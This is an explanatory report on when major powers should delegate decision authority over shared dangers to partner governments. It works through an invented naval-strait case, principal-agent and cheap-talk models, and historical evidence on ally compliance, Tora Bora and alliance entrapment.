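# Delegating decision authority over shared high-stakes risks to partner governments

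## What a government hands over when it lets a partner decide

A government delegates a decision when it lets another government make a choice it could have made itself. Major powers face the question of whether to delegate when they share a grave danger with a partner government, meaning an ally or another cooperating state. The danger might be an armed attack, a bank failure that spreads across a border or an accident with a powerful technology. The partner may be closer to the danger and see it sooner, or any response may have to start from its territory. It may also refuse to help unless it gets a say. The same question now arises over the most capable AI systems, which a company can build in one country and run from data centres in another.

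*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) lists several benefits states get from delegating authority: expertise built up through repeated work, promises that are more credible because an outsider can check them, a way of settling disputes, and relief from renegotiating every detail. Speed is another benefit when a danger moves fast. In return, the state gives up control. Bradley and Kelley think the drawbacks of delegation are particularly large in security, because the preservation of the state is at issue, and they give the example of a government that allows foreign officials to direct its troops.

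Decision authority has several parts, and they carry very different risks. A government can hand over one part and keep the rest.

### Five things a partner may receive

In an invented case, Orland is a large naval power and Tessen is its small ally. The main ports of both countries lie behind a narrow strait on Tessen's coast, which a hostile fleet could pass through in four hours. Their defence is to close the strait with mines. This would stop both countries' trade, and a stray mine could sink a ferry. But if the strait were open when a hostile fleet attacked, both countries would lose their ports permanently.

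Orland might give Tessen only information, in the form of hourly satellite pictures of the hostile fleet. Tessen could then argue with Orland's officials on equal terms and warn its own towns. Orland would still hold decision authority, the recognised power to settle whether an action is taken.

Suppose instead that Orland promises to close the strait whenever Tessen's admiralty declares that the hostile fleet has put to sea. Tessen now has the right to judge whether the danger is present. Its declaration is the trigger, the event that allows or obliges a party to act under the terms of a grant. Orland's minister still signs the order and its sailors still lay the mines, but the signature is a formality if Orland keeps its word. The right to make a finding of fact can carry a lot of power, as it does for the UN Security Council. The Council's power to act begins when it determines that there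 is a "threat to the peace", and Bradley and Kelley give the vagueness of that phrase as one reason why the grant to the Council is so extensive.

A government gives up more when it lets a partner start the response. Tessen's admiral can then order Orland's minelayers to begin without any message passing through Orland's capital, so Orland has no chance to refuse. Under the promise to act on Tessen's declaration, Orland could still have broken its word, though doing so would have damaged its reputation.

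Orland could instead give Tessen the power to block or stop a closure of the strait. It might agree to lay no mines without Tessen's consent (a consent right, or veto). It might also let Tessen halt a closure already under way and have the channel swept (stop authority). A partner with only these powers can never make Orland close the strait, but it can leave both countries' ports open to an enemy fleet.

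Last, Tessen may have custody of the weapons. It guards Orland's mines in a depot on its shore, while Orland keeps the only devices that arm them. Tessen may not use the mines, and Orland can reach them only with Tessen's cooperation. This division of control can fail, since Tessen's guards can lock Orland out and its engineers, with enough time, may find a way around the arming devices. Nuclear allies have built the most elaborate arrangements of this sort.

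A real agreement can mix these. Tessen could judge the danger and guard the mines without being able to start anything.

Grants of authority also vary in size. Bradley and Kelley measure the independence of a body that receives authority by the precision of its mandate, the oversight it works under, its decision procedures, its funding and how hard it is for a state to leave. All of these except funding apply easily to a partner state. "Tessen may close the strait when ten warships pass the outer buoy" is a much smaller grant than "Tessen may close the strait when it sees fit", and with enough oversight, even a grant that sounds alarming may leave almost no discretion. Difficulty of leaving is the easiest of these measures to underrate. In 2005 the United States withdrew from a protocol on settling disputes over consular relations, which was easy to leave because it stood alone. Bradley and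 Kelley point out that leaving the euro would be much harder because the currency is tied to so much else. If Orland wrote its grant into the treaty that gives it naval bases in Tessen, it could take the authority back only by putting the bases at risk.

### Consultation, pooling and pre-delegation

A government that consults its partner asks for an opinion and stays free to ignore it. The partner can still influence the decision. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, study South Korea during three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. They describe how a weaker ally can use official meetings to explain how escalation would harm it, set conditions on its own support and say which courses of action it could not publicly endorse. The stronger ally still makes the decision. Bradley and Kelley also don't count the annual summits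 of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, as delegation, because the leaders may reach agreements but their governments have granted the group no authority in advance.

A promise to act is not a delegation either. *High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026), an essay on when a state may justifiably break a defence promise, quotes Article 5 of the NATO treaty, which obliges each member to assist an ally under armed attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". Each member is bound to help but still decides for itself what help to send.

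Pooling, in which several states hand a decision to a body they sit in themselves, such as a council or a conference of treaty members, is harder to classify. Many scholars of the European Union do not count it as delegation, because no separate agent receives the authority. Bradley and Kelley do, because a member can lose the vote and still be bound. In the International Monetary Fund, for instance, some amendments take effect over objections once 85 percent of the voting power favours them. For a major power, the practical difference is that pooling lets it take part in the decision. Orland would have a vote, and perhaps a veto, in a joint strait commission, but would have neither if it delegated to Tessen alone.

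A grant from Orland to Tessen falls outside Bradley and Kelley's definition, which requires two or more states to grant authority to an international body. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) has a definition that fits better. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal (the party that gives the authority) to an agent (the party that acts for it), limited in time or scope and revocable. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues also write mainly about international organisations, but they mention in a note that a state might delegate to a third state.

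Pre-delegation keeps the decision inside one government. Orland's prime minister tells an Orland officer at the strait that if the fleet appears, he may close the strait without asking again. The officer may have as much freedom as Tessen's admiral would have had, but Orland trained and promoted him, can relieve him by telephone and can put him on trial afterwards. Tessen's admiral answers to Tessen's ministers, who answer to Tessen's voters.

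Scholars disagree about how often states delegate authority. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argue that meaningful grants of sovereignty are extremely rare and tightly limited where they exist, whereas Bradley and Kelley find grants of authority in much of international cooperation. The two pairs disagree partly because Bradley and Kelley count bodies that can only give advice. They differ less on binding power over security, where Bradley and Kelley's own account of the drawbacks of delegation suggests that grants would be few.

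### Why an agent may not do what the principal wants

Economists and political scientists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. It has three ingredients, all present at the strait. Tessen's radar crew know whether last night's echo was a warship or a fishing boat, but Orland sees only their report (hidden information). Tessen has promised to staff the watch station day and night, but Orland can observe only that no alarm came, which would be true whether the sea was quiet or nobody was on watch (hidden action). Tessen may also want something different from Orland. It will be slow to close the strait if it lives off ferry traffic, and may be quick to close it if it has a quarrel with the hostile power. Tessen's bias is the difference between the action it would prefer and the action Orland would prefer if both knew the same facts.

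These factors are harmful mainly in combination. Hidden information matters much less when the two governments want the same thing, and a known bias is manageable when Orland can see everything Tessen does. The same grant of authority is therefore a greater sacrifice for some states than for others. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic. Both may accept identical nuclear restrictions, but the Dominican Republic gives up almost nothing, because it has neither the ability nor the wish to build the weapons.

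Hawkins and colleagues call unwanted independent action by an agent "slack", and they divide it into shirking (too little effort, like the empty chair) and slippage (policy that drifts toward the agent's own preferences, like the late closure). Principals try to limit slack by screening agents beforehand, monitoring them and punishing them. These controls take effort even when the agent is honest, so the benefits of granting authority have to outweigh the effort of supervision as well as the harm from betrayal.

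A body given wide discretion may not be free to use it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could choose their sites and methods but had little autonomy because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

Their book is fairly optimistic overall, concluding that effective delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one. That finding concerns international organisations, whose members often control the budget and the appointments. The United States, for example, withheld its UN dues in the 1990s until the organisation reformed. Tessen has its own treasury and navy, so I don't expect the optimism to apply fully there.

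### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies face a version of this problem even when they haven't delegated any decisions. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, built his account around two fears, abandonment and entrapment, a pair he credits to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum. Snyder uses "abandonment" to mean that an ally reneges on a specific obligation; Rubin also includes desertion in peacetime, before any threat has appeared. Entrapment happens when a partner's decision draws a state into a conflict or loss over interests that it shares only partly or not at all.

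Reducing one fear tends to raise the other. If Orland backs Tessen without conditions, Tessen stops worrying about abandonment and may pick a fight. If Orland keeps its distance, it is safer from Tessen's quarrels, but Tessen may look for another protector. Stronger allies usually worry more about entrapment and weaker ones about abandonment. Peh and colleagues add that a weaker ally can feel both fears at once, and more acutely, because it has fewer means of escape. They cite Japan in the late 1950s, which hosted American bases, feared being pulled into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and had no way under its treaty to influence American conduct.

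Entrapment sometimes results from moral hazard, in which Tessen takes more risk because Orland will bear part of the consequences. It can also be deliberate. *How to entrap your protector*, a study of the crisis before the Crimean War, describes a strategy in which a weak state makes its own defeat likely so that a stronger one will step in. Scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* that researchers have identified no case of American entrapment in war.

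An ally that entraps its protector acts on its own authority. Orland could leave the alliance, but Hawkins and colleagues argue that a principal must be able to end the relationship and must also have granted the authority. Orland never had authority over Tessen's gunboats to grant. Letting Tessen start the closure would be different, because it would give Tessen directly what an entrapping ally has to engineer. Snyder observes that a firm, explicit commitment gives a state more leverage over its adversary, while a vague one gives it more bargaining power over its ally. Letting the ally start the response is about as firm as a commitment can get, so Orland would deter the hostile fleet well but have little bargaining power left over Tessen. A veto for Tessen would instead ease Tessen's fear of entrapment and leave Orland with a fear close to abandonment, that its partner will withhold consent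 when the fleet is at sea.

### When nobody can undo the loss

Most bad delegations can be corrected. A ministry that hires a bad contractor loses some money, dismisses the contractor and chooses better next time. Orland can revoke its grant after the fleet has passed, but it will still have no ports. It also cannot learn by trial and error, since the event it cares about may happen only once. Revoking the grant leaves Tessen beside the strait with its own forces. Control therefore depends little on punishment and more on screening and monitoring beforehand.

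Unlike a contractor, who can walk away from a failed job, Tessen would suffer from a failure because its own ports lie behind the strait. Shared harm brings the two governments' aims closer, but only to the extent that they share it. If Tessen has a tenth of the trade and all of the ferries, it will weigh the risk of a stray mine against the benefit of an open strait quite differently from Orland.

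A major power can safely grant a partner authority over a danger like this if the expected harm, as the major power would count it, is no greater than under the best available alternative, and if the major power can take the authority back in time.

An example with invented numbers shows why a government should compare delegation with the best alternative, which may not be the present arrangement. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 100, losing the ports does 1,000 units of harm, and a needless closure does 5. The example ignores the small harm from closing the strait in a real attack.

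| Who can order the closure | Attacks missed | Needless closures | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orland's capital | 5 in 10 | 1 in 10 years | 5.0 + 0.5 = 5.5 |
| Tessen's admiral | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 years | 1.0 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| An Orland officer at the strait | 2 in 10 | 1 in 10 years | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

Delegating the decision to Tessen is clearly better than leaving it in the capital, but it fails the test because pre-delegating to Orland's own officer would be better still. If Tessen refuses to have an Orland officer on its shore, that option is unavailable, and delegating to Tessen passes the first part of the test.

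"In time" means that Orland can notice a misuse and take the authority back before the misuse causes irreversible harm. Suppose Tessen's admiral orders a closure for bad reasons and the mines arm themselves after four hours. If Orland notices within an hour and can countermand the order in another half hour, the grant passes. If the treaty requires six months' notice and the crews obey Tessen until the notice runs out, the grant fails, even though a lawyer would call it revocable.

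Governments often delegate because the capital is too slow to decide, but it may then also be too slow to take the decision back. Countermanding an order is easier than giving one, since it usually requires fewer facts, but the power to countermand doesn't help if Tessen's watch crew are asleep when the fleet comes in. Orland therefore also needs its own power to close the strait, so the grant to Tessen cannot be exclusive.

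## Deciding whether delegation can be worth its risk

If Orland can take its authority back in time, whether it should grant any depends on the other half of the test, which compares the expected harm from delegating with the harm under the best alternative. Economists and political scientists have studied that comparison for decades, mostly in firms and legislatures. Their models are crude but useful, because they quantify how much disagreement a government can tolerate, which is hard to guess.

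In the standard version, x is the amount of protection the situation needs. For the strait, 0 might mean leaving it open and 1 might mean mining its whole width. Tessen sees x, while Orland knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Orland's loss is the square of the gap between the protection chosen and x, so an error twice as large produces four times the loss. Tessen's loss is calculated the same way but from x + b, where b is its bias. A bias of 0.1 means that Tessen always wants to mine an extra tenth of the strait's width compared with what Orland would want on the same facts.

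### What ignorance, delegation and advice cost

If Orland decides without knowing x, its best choice is 1/2, and its average squared error is 1/12. If it delegates, Tessen always chooses x + b, and the squared error is b². Delegation is therefore better when b is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29. This limit is generous, since Tessen can be off by more than a quarter of the scale.

Orland could also ask Tessen what it sees and then decide for itself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how useful advice is when the adviser wants something different. Suppose b is 0.1 and the strait needs 0.4, so Tessen wants 0.5. If Orland took Tessen's reports at face value, Tessen would report 0.5. Orland expects this and subtracts 0.1, so Tessen reports 0.6, and so on, which means Orland can't trust any exact figure.

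A vague report can be. Suppose Tessen says "low" when the need is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and Orland responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the need is exactly 0.3, Tessen would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below that point it prefers the low response and above it the high one, so it has no reason to lie. Sobel and Crawford showed that equilibrium advice always takes this form, in which the adviser reveals only which range the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

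The number of ranges, N, falls as the bias grows. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the arithmetic for equally likely values of x. Each range must be 4b longer than the one before it, so two ranges fit only if b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12 and four only if it is below 1/24. A range of length L adds L³/12 to Orland's loss, and the total is

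loss with advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N equal ranges, and the second is the extra loss because the ranges are unequal. With b = 0.1, two ranges fit and the loss from advice is 0.021 + 0.010 = 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating. With b = 0.2, "low" covers only needs below 0.1, and the loss is 0.061 with advice and 0.040 with delegation.

| Bias b | Ranges in the best advice | Advice | Delegation | Delegation with the best ceiling |
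|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The last column shows Orland's loss if it lets Tessen choose freely up to a ceiling. The best ceiling, 1 − b, cuts the loss to b² − 4b³/3. With that ceiling, Orland loses less by delegating than by deciding uninformed for any bias up to 1/2.

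With two or more ranges, the second term of the advice formula is at least b², so in this model delegation beats any advice that conveys information. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that this is because a given bias distorts an agent's reports far more than its choices. Dessein also found that a principal who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto, except when the conflict is extreme. This finding weighs against keeping a power to countermand a partner's orders, but it concerns average losses, and Orland wants that power because of a rare misuse it could never repair.

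Delegation beats advice only because advisers distort their reports. If Tessen told the truth, Orland would choose x itself and lose nothing. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested this in a laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Their interests agreed in three situations and clashed in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they clashed, and their messages conveyed more information than the simplest theoretical predictions allowed. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the messages. Allied staffs who share a watch room every day might well be franker than the theory assumes, which would make asking for advice a better option than it appears in the table.

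There are theoretical exceptions too. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that either arrangement can work better if the size and direction of the conflict depend on facts only the agent knows. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior one with the opposite bias. The senior official's filtering makes the junior more willing to be candid, so delegation does worse than advice for some degrees of disagreement.

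Other assumptions favour advice. The figures in the table assume that the two governments settle on the most informative ranges available. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that both sides prefer those ranges in this version of the model, but an exchange in which Tessen says nothing useful and Orland ignores it is also stable. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that delegation has only one equilibrium in its model and so avoids this risk. The squared error also assumes a particular dislike of large mistakes. That may matter less than it seems, since Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in the field depend on risk aversion.

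### When too little protection is far worse than too much

So far, the loss from a shortfall in protection has been the same as the loss from an excess of the same size. That is wrong for the strait, where a missed attack did 200 times the harm of a needless closure in the earlier example. The following extension, which was developed for this report and isn't taken from any of the papers named, assigns a larger loss to a shortfall than to an equal excess.

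Let too little protection cost k times as much as too much. If Orland chooses a level a in ignorance, the expected loss from needs below a is a³/3 and the expected loss from needs above it is k(1 − a)³/3. Raising a slightly increases the first at the rate a² and reduces the second at the rate k(1 − a)². Orland should stop where the two rates are equal:

a² = k(1 − a)², so a = √k/(1 + √k)

Putting this value back into the two losses and adding them gives

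loss in ignorance = k/(3(1 + √k)²)

When k = 1, Orland's expected loss is again 1/12. When k = 100, Orland mines ten elevenths of the strait and its expected loss rises to 0.275.

Now the direction of Tessen's bias matters. A lax partner chooses x − b, always too little, and costs Orland kb². An over-cautious partner chooses x + b and costs only b². Setting each equal to the loss in ignorance gives the largest bias at which delegation still helps:

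lax partner: b = 1/(√3(1 + √k))

over-cautious partner: b = √k/(√3(1 + √k))

| Cost of too little relative to too much (k) | Orland's choice in ignorance | Loss in ignorance | Limit for a lax partner | Limit for an over-cautious partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.192 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.313 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

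At k = 100, delegating to a lax partner is worth the risk only if the partner agrees with Orland to within about a twentieth of the scale, whereas an over-cautious partner can be off by half the scale. Orland can tolerate more over-caution because it would mine nearly everything itself if it had to decide without knowing the facts. A partner that mines too much is hardly worse than that, and it at least responds to the facts.

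These limits are approximate, partly because the formulas ignore that Tessen cannot lay fewer than zero mines or close more than the whole strait. Accounting for this barely changes the limit for a lax partner but raises the limit for an over-cautious one to about 0.73. The limits also assume that if Orland doesn't delegate, it decides uninformed. Orland could instead ask for advice, and because it can ignore bad advice, having that option can only make the true limits tighter.

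A lax partner is more useful if Orland sets a minimum that Tessen can't go below. The best minimum is √k times the bias. For k = 100 and a bias of 0.05, Tessen must mine at least half the strait, and the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16. With the best minimum, delegating is better than deciding uninformed for biases up to 1/11 (about 0.09), instead of 0.05.

The large tolerance for caution makes sense only when unneeded protection does little harm, as when mines block trade for a week. If a closure might itself start a war, too much protection is the ruinous error, and Orland should apply the strict limit to the partner that is too ready to act.

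Orland also has no good reason to believe that all values of x are equally likely, since the attack it fears may never have happened before. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop this assumption and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. With a symmetric loss, full delegation is the best non-random rule when b is no more than 1/2, and a choice made in advance is best when b is larger. Drawing the agent's permitted options at random does better still, cutting the worst-case loss from 1/4 to at most 3/16 when b is 1/2, though it is hard to imagine a defence treaty working this way. If we extend the worst-case comparison to the lopsided loss, a lax partner beats Orland's best fixed choice only when the partner's bias is below 1/11. So the strict limit on lax partners doesn't depend on assuming that every need is equally likely.

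### The ally principle and its exceptions

A government with several possible partners seems to have an easy choice, because it can follow the ally principle. *Theories of Delegation* (Hammond, Glazer and Bendor, 2001) defines this principle as delegating to agents with similar goals. In the even model, the principle follows directly from the loss of b².

When laxity does much more harm than over-caution, though, closeness is a poor guide to which partner is better. At k = 100, a partner that is too lax by 0.05 causes Orland a loss of 0.25, while one that is over-cautious by 0.3 causes a loss of 0.09. A lax partner has to be √k times as close as an over-cautious one to be equally good, which is ten times as close in this case.

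A better-informed ally can also be a better choice than one whose preferences are closer to the delegating government's. Suppose one ally has a bias of only 0.05 but a typical error of 0.2 in reading the danger, and another has a bias of 0.15 but reads it perfectly. If overreacting and underreacting are equally harmful, and errors are as likely to be high as low, the expected loss is 0.05² + 0.2² = 0.0425 with the first ally and 0.15² = 0.0225 with the second.

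In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, when gathering information takes effort, a principal can do better by choosing an agent whose beliefs or preferences differ somewhat from its own. An ally that shares Orland's settled view of the hostile fleet may see little point in sending out another patrol.

The ally principle also treats the partner as one person, but Orland would be delegating to a cabinet, an admiralty and a watch crew. *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* shows that having several layers of hierarchy with different preferences is enough to undercut the principle. A friendly prime minister in Tessen is therefore weak evidence of what its navy will do.

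Deterrence is another exception. Hammond and colleagues discuss how delegation can overcome commitment problems, in which a principal wants to make a threat or promise that it would later prefer not to keep. If the hostile power knows that Orland would hesitate to close the strait, delegating the decision to an ally known to be readier may prevent the attack. The ally's bias is useful here because it differs from Orland's own preference, but it also brings the risk of entrapment. The even-loss model counts neither the deterrence nor the entrapment.

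### Authority gives the holder a reason to find out

We have assumed so far that Tessen knows x without effort. In practice, it has to pay for radar, patrols and analysts. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) argues that an agent puts less effort into learning the facts when it expects to be overruled, because it gains less from knowing them. Taking away the principal's power to overrule therefore makes the agent investigate more, but the principal loses control and has less reason to investigate itself.

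In their model, each side learns the facts with some probability, and nothing happens if neither does. A principal with authority picks its own favourite response if it is informed, and otherwise approves whatever an informed agent proposes. In an invented example, Orland's favourite response is worth 1 to Orland, and Tessen's favourite is worth 0.8 to Orland. Orland learns the facts 50% of the time. Tessen learns them 40% of the time if Orland can overrule it and 80% of the time if Orland can't.

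Orland keeps authority: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.66

Orland delegates: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

Delegating is the better choice here because of Tessen's extra effort. If Orland learned the facts 9 times in 10, keeping authority would be worth 0.93 and delegating 0.82, even if the difference in effort stayed the same. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal with very good information of its own should keep the decision.

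Delegation does not always increase the agent's effort. Aghion and Tirole describe an agent with full authority that already knows of an option that is comfortable for itself but bad for the principal, and may take it without investigating. If leaving the strait open always suits Tessen's ferry companies, giving Tessen full authority could lead to fewer patrols. Aghion and Tirole propose that the principal rule the option out in advance, or keep a veto in case it turns up later.

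They also separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with too much to do or too little time approves proposals it cannot assess. Orland might refuse on principle to delegate and still sign every closure order Tessen sends. It would then lose much of the control it would have lost by delegating, and Tessen would have less reason to get the facts right than if the decision were formally its own.

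### Unknown and changing bias

Orland will rarely know b. If Tessen is as likely to want 0.1 too much as 0.1 too little, its bias averages zero. When costs are even, not knowing the direction of the bias hardly matters, because the loss is 0.01 either way. When k = 100, the loss is 0.01 half the time and 1 the other half. The average is 0.505, nearly twice the loss from deciding in ignorance.

*Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) studies voters who must write a constitution before they know what their future politicians will want. It finds that the voters should set both a floor and a cap on policy and leave politicians free in between. The range should widen with uncertainty about the state of the world and narrow with uncertainty about the politicians' bias. A paper by He et al. reaches a stricter answer for a principal that knows only the largest bias its agent could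 have, which is to use the rule that would be best if the agent had that bias.

Suppose Tessen's present government is lax by 0.02, which gives Orland a loss of 0.04 when k is 100, and the opposition is lax by 0.2, which gives a loss of 4. By the same formulas, if Orland could not withdraw the grant after an election, it would do better to decide in ignorance than to delegate once the opposition had more than about a 6 percent chance of winning. A grant that expires at each Tessen election avoids most of this risk, provided that the new government doesn't refuse to give up the authority.

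Orland can also watch for signs of change in Tessen's politics. Jain and Roy find that when a principal can fix in advance how much freedom its agent will have, the most valuable news is that the conflict of interest is large, because the principal then knows when to take discretion away. Small shifts in Tessen's politics matter much less.

### Moral hazard and the option of finding out directly

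These models leave out moral hazard because they assume that Tessen responds to the danger but doesn't affect it. Knowing it could close the strait whenever it liked, Tessen could harass the hostile fleet and make attacks more common. The standard loss would not include this harm, because it measures only the gap between the protection chosen and the protection needed, and Tessen could still match the two perfectly.

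In the earlier strait example, with an attack chance of 1 in 100, the expected harm was 5.5 a year if Orland's capital decided and 3.5 if Tessen's admiral did. If the grant emboldened Tessen enough to triple that chance, the harm from missed attacks would rise from 1.0 to 3.0, bringing the admiral's total to 5.5, the same as the capital's. Whether partners really behave this way has to be checked against the historical record. Orland needs at least a rough estimate of this effect before delegating, because it can't be inferred from the bias alone.

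Comparing delegation with deciding in ignorance also makes delegation look better than it is, since a major power can often buy its own information. Suppose satellites could tell Orland that the need lies within a band of width w. With even costs, Orland's loss would be w²/12, so its own estimate would beat delegation whenever the band was narrower than about 3.5 times Tessen's bias. For a bias of 0.1, that is a third of the scale. With k = 100 and a lax partner, the band could be up to 19 times as wide as the bias before delegation did better. Even a partner that is lax by only 0.02 would then be no better than satellites that narrowed the need to a band of 0.38. Orland would also have to pay for the satellites, but the price may be small for a rich country facing the loss of its ports.

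Better information can also make the partner's information less useful. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert's advice may become less informative when the decision-maker has private information of its own. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that in some settings a decision-maker is worse off with better outside information, or with more advisers. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from its superior's withholds information that would help the superior investigate, because a better-informed superior would overrule it more often. An agent that nobody can overrule doesn't have this reason to withhold information. So if Orland runs a satellite programme and keeps decision authority, Tessen might withhold its radar data, and Orland should subtract that loss from the value of the satellites.

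## Choosing a partner: what the record says about compliance and entrapment

A government choosing a partner has to estimate how much of an agreement the partner will carry out, and whether backing the partner will make a fight more likely. There is little direct evidence on either point, because major powers have rarely let another government start a response for them. Researchers have instead studied two similar situations, in which powers fought a war through a local government or promised to defend an ally.

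### How often partners comply

The most systematic count of compliance comes from counterinsurgency wars, in which an outside power sends troops to help a local government fight rebels. For *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), the political scientist Barbara Elias went through thousands of American, Soviet and Indian government documents, identified 460 specific requests from intervening powers to their local allies, and recorded whether the ally complied with each one. The requests come from the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and India's intervention in Sri Lanka. For four more wars, such as Cuba's in Angola and Egypt's in Yemen, she relied on secondary histories and outside observers.

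Allies complied with about a third of the requests and partly complied with another third, and Elias found this pattern consistent across the wars. That is a low rate for governments that often depended on the intervener to survive. Her explanation is that when an intervener defines success as a local government that can stand on its own, it cannot easily discard the one it has, and the local leaders know this.

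Compliance depended partly on whether the ally could carry out the request and whether the two sides' interests converged on it, as in Elias's model. It also depended on how acute the enemy threat was and whether the intervener could do the job alone. According to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), when interests diverge, the intervener has significant leverage only if it could act without the ally. Orland is considering a grant to Tessen largely because it can't defend the strait without Tessen's shore, so it would lack significant leverage over Tessen when their interests diverged.

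Shared interests don't guarantee effort either. In a separate article, Elias studied 144 American requests for local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan to contribute to security that would benefit the whole alliance. The allies free-rode 45 percent of the time, and the likelihood depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. Orland could not exclude Tessen from the benefits of an open strait.

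These figures have limits. An intervener's archives record the requests it chose to make, and officials may not ask for things they know the ally will refuse. The archives also leave out much of what an ally does unprompted. The allies were weak governments at war with some of their own citizens, so a stable state with a professional navy would probably do better than one in three. The count is most useful as evidence against the common assumption that a partner dependent on a major power will do what that power wants.

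Walter Ladwig's *The Forgotten Front* (2017) compares American support for governments fighting insurgents in the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador, and finds that Washington got more compliance by attaching conditions to its aid than by giving aid freely and hoping for cooperation in return. *Proxy Wars* (2019), edited by Eli Berman and David Lake, applies a single principal-agent model to nine cases, from German-occupied Denmark to Pakistan after 2001. It finds that local agents generally worked harder to suppress violence when the patron tied rewards and punishments to results, but that patrons often failed to do so.

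Both books rely on a few hand-picked cases, and patrons may impose conditions mainly where they expect success. Priebe and colleagues also found that American attempts to restrain allies by promising aid or threatening to withhold it had a mixed record.

### Tora Bora, December 2001

In December 2001, American officers believed they had found Osama bin Laden in the mountains of Tora Bora in eastern Afghanistan, a few miles from Pakistan. According to *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009), a staff report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, fewer than 100 American commandos were on the scene. The defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and the campaign's commander, General Tommy Franks, left most of the ground assault to Afghan militias. They relied on Pakistan's Frontier Corps, a loosely organised force, to seal the border, and Franks turned down requests for American troops to block the mountain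 paths. Rumsfeld worried that a large American presence would provoke a backlash.

The militia commanders were rivals for power in the region around Jalalabad, and the CIA was paying them. They cared much less than Washington did about catching bin Laden. It was Ramadan, and many of their fighters left the battlefield in the evening to break the fast. One commander, Haji Zaman, arranged a ceasefire so that al-Qaeda's fighters could surrender. They did not surrender, and the pause gave them time to move. Pakistan had to weigh guarding the border against the risk of unrest in its tribal areas and against its rivalry with India, which turned into a military standoff after gunmen attacked India's parliament on 13 December. Bin Laden walked into Pakistan on or around 16 December, according to the Senate staff, and American forces killed him there almost ten years later.

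Washington had kept all the formal authority. It chose the target and the plan, and it could have sent its own troops. But the militias held the ground, so Zaman could halt the attack without asking anyone. Washington also couldn't take authority back in time, because American officers could reject the ceasefire but not recover the lost hours.

Franks and others later defended the plan by saying that the intelligence on bin Laden's location was inconclusive. The Senate staff reject this, though they wrote with hindsight and for a chairman, John Kerry, who had used Tora Bora against President Bush in the 2004 election. They also judge that enough American troops were in or near Afghanistan to try to block bin Laden's escape. Nobody can know whether those troops would have caught him in such terrain, but using them would not have depended on the militias' goodwill.

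The same method had worked a month earlier, when Afghan forces with American air support took Kabul, which they badly wanted for themselves. A partner's success at one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at another in which it has less at stake.

### How often allies pull the United States into conflict

Another danger is that a partner does too much. Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011) distinguishes entanglement, in which a state enters a conflict because of an alliance, from the narrower case of entrapment, in which the ally's hawkish behaviour causes the conflict. Kim argues that entrapment is rare because governments anticipate it and limit what they promise.

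Alliances seem to have rarely drawn the United States into conflict. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examined all 188 militarised disputes involving the United States from 1948 to 2010, which ranged from threats of force to full wars. Beckley found signs of entanglement in 18 of them, belonging to five episodes: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in those, he found that Washington had other important motives, limited its support or kept the conflict from growing. He also found at least four cases in which allies held the United States back from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or went back on a commitment.

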